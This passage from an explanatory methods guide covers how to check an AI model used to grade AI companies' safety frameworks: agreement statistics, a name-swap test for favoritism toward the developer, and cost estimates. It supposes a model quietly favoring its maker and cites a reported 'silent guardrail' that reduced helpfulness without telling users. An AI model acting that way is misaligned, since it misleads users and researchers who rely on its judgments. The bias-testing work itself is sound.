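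The two people then discuss those six entries and settle on 25 covered and 15 not covered. They look at the model's answers only after that. Suppose the model called 21 of the 25 covered, and wrongly called one of the other 15 covered. It agrees with them on 35 of 40 entries, or 88%, with a kappa of 0.74, which is higher than the two people's kappa with each other. But four of its five errors were overlooked coverage, so it missed 16% of the covered entries, more than three times the rate in the previous example. A paper that reported only the kappa would leave out the weakness that matters most for counting orphans. The sample is small, so the true rate could be well above or below 16%, but this result would be reason enough to reread every document in which the model had found nothing.

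A tool like Concord could do these calculations for a larger sample. Since Fable 5 wrote Concord, a careful user would first test it on data with known answers.

Much of this is possible only if the author discloses more than the fact that an AI helped with the research. A reader needs the exact model, the dates of use, the instructions it received, the saved documents, the rows that Opus 4.8 answered, and the entries that a person later changed. The changed entries are probably the least commonly disclosed, but they are the most useful because they show where the model went wrong and whether anyone checked its work.

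### Anthropic's model as a judge of Anthropic

If the comparison includes Anthropic, the company's own model helped assess it alongside its competitors. Anthropic trained Fable 5, chose how it should behave, and stands to gain from a favorable result. That doesn't show that the model is biased. Anthropic reported at launch that an automated assessment found little misaligned behavior, such as deception, in the underlying model. But Anthropic ran that assessment itself, and favoritism toward the developer is a different problem.

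If Claude Fable 5 were biased toward Anthropic, this would be harder to spot in its vocabulary than in crude praise. Anthropic's compliance framework has a heading for sabotage, while OpenAI's policy covers much of the same danger under "sandbagging" and "undermining safeguards". A model that treated Anthropic's terms as standard could find a gap in OpenAI's policy where only the wording differs. The choice of risks could also introduce bias, since a list that included automated AI research and left out manipulation would favor Anthropic. The opposite bias is also possible if training against favoritism has made the model harsher on its maker.

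If Vigil Harbor's account of the silent guardrail is right, Anthropic was prepared to make its model less helpful on one subject without telling the user. Nothing suggests it has done this for questions about its own policies, but a researcher can't rule it out by reading the model's answers.

Swapping the company names is a better test. A researcher takes 100 passages from several companies' frameworks, removes product names and other identifying details, and asks the model whether each passage commits the company to an assessment or a safeguard. The researcher submits each passage twice, labeled once as Anthropic's and once as OpenAI's. Only the label differs, so an unbiased model should give the same answer both times, apart from random variation.

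Suppose the model answers "yes" to 62 passages under Anthropic's name and 55 under OpenAI's. It answers yes to 52 passages under both names, so the useful evidence comes from the 13 where the answer changed. Of these, 10 got a yes only as Anthropic's and 3 only as OpenAI's. If the label made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time, which is suspicious but inconclusive. If 200 passages showed the same pattern, with a split of 20 to 6, that probability would fall below 1%.

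The test is cheap. Because answers vary from run to run, a researcher might give the model each of the 100 passages ten times under each name, for a total of 2,000 requests. If each request used 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of input and 1,000 of output, the total would be $120 at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The researcher should also watch for fallbacks to Opus 4.8, because thousands of nearly identical requests might look like an attempt to copy the model.

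Its main weakness is that the model may recognize a passage regardless of its label, because these documents are well known and widely quoted. Paraphrasing the passages or adding some invented ones would help. So would running the real comparison through models from OpenAI and Google as well. Those models also have conflicts of interest, but each in favor of a different company. If every model favored its own developer, the pattern would be obvious. If all of them agreed, favoritism would be an unlikely explanation, though they could still share a mistake.

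Human grades are of limited use for checking whether Fable 5 favors Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework among the five companies compared earlier, so a fair model and a biased one would both rank Anthropic first. The gap between the model's scores and human scores is more informative. SaferAI's researchers scored Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. If Fable 5 read the same versions, applied the same criteria and gave scores of 41%, 35% and 22%, all three would be higher than the human scores, but Anthropic's by 7 points and the others' by only 2. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart in the human scores, so even a slight bias could decide which came first. However, SaferAI published its scores in 2025, and Fable 5 may have seen them in training. If it did, a close match would be weak evidence that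 it scored the companies fairly.

These tests all examine how the model classifies text. Bias may do more harm in the model's explanations, which have no single right answer to check against. Anthropic's policy omits cyberattacks and OpenAI's omits persuasion, and a writer could defensibly say of either company that it "handles the risk by other means" or that it "dropped the risk". A researcher could test for this bias by describing one such omission, attributing it to Anthropic in half the requests and to OpenAI in the other half, and asking the model to explain it. Raters who can't see the company's name would then score how charitable each explanation is. Until someone has run that test, the author should write those explanations without the model's help, or at least have someone with no connection to any of the companies check that they treat each company evenly.
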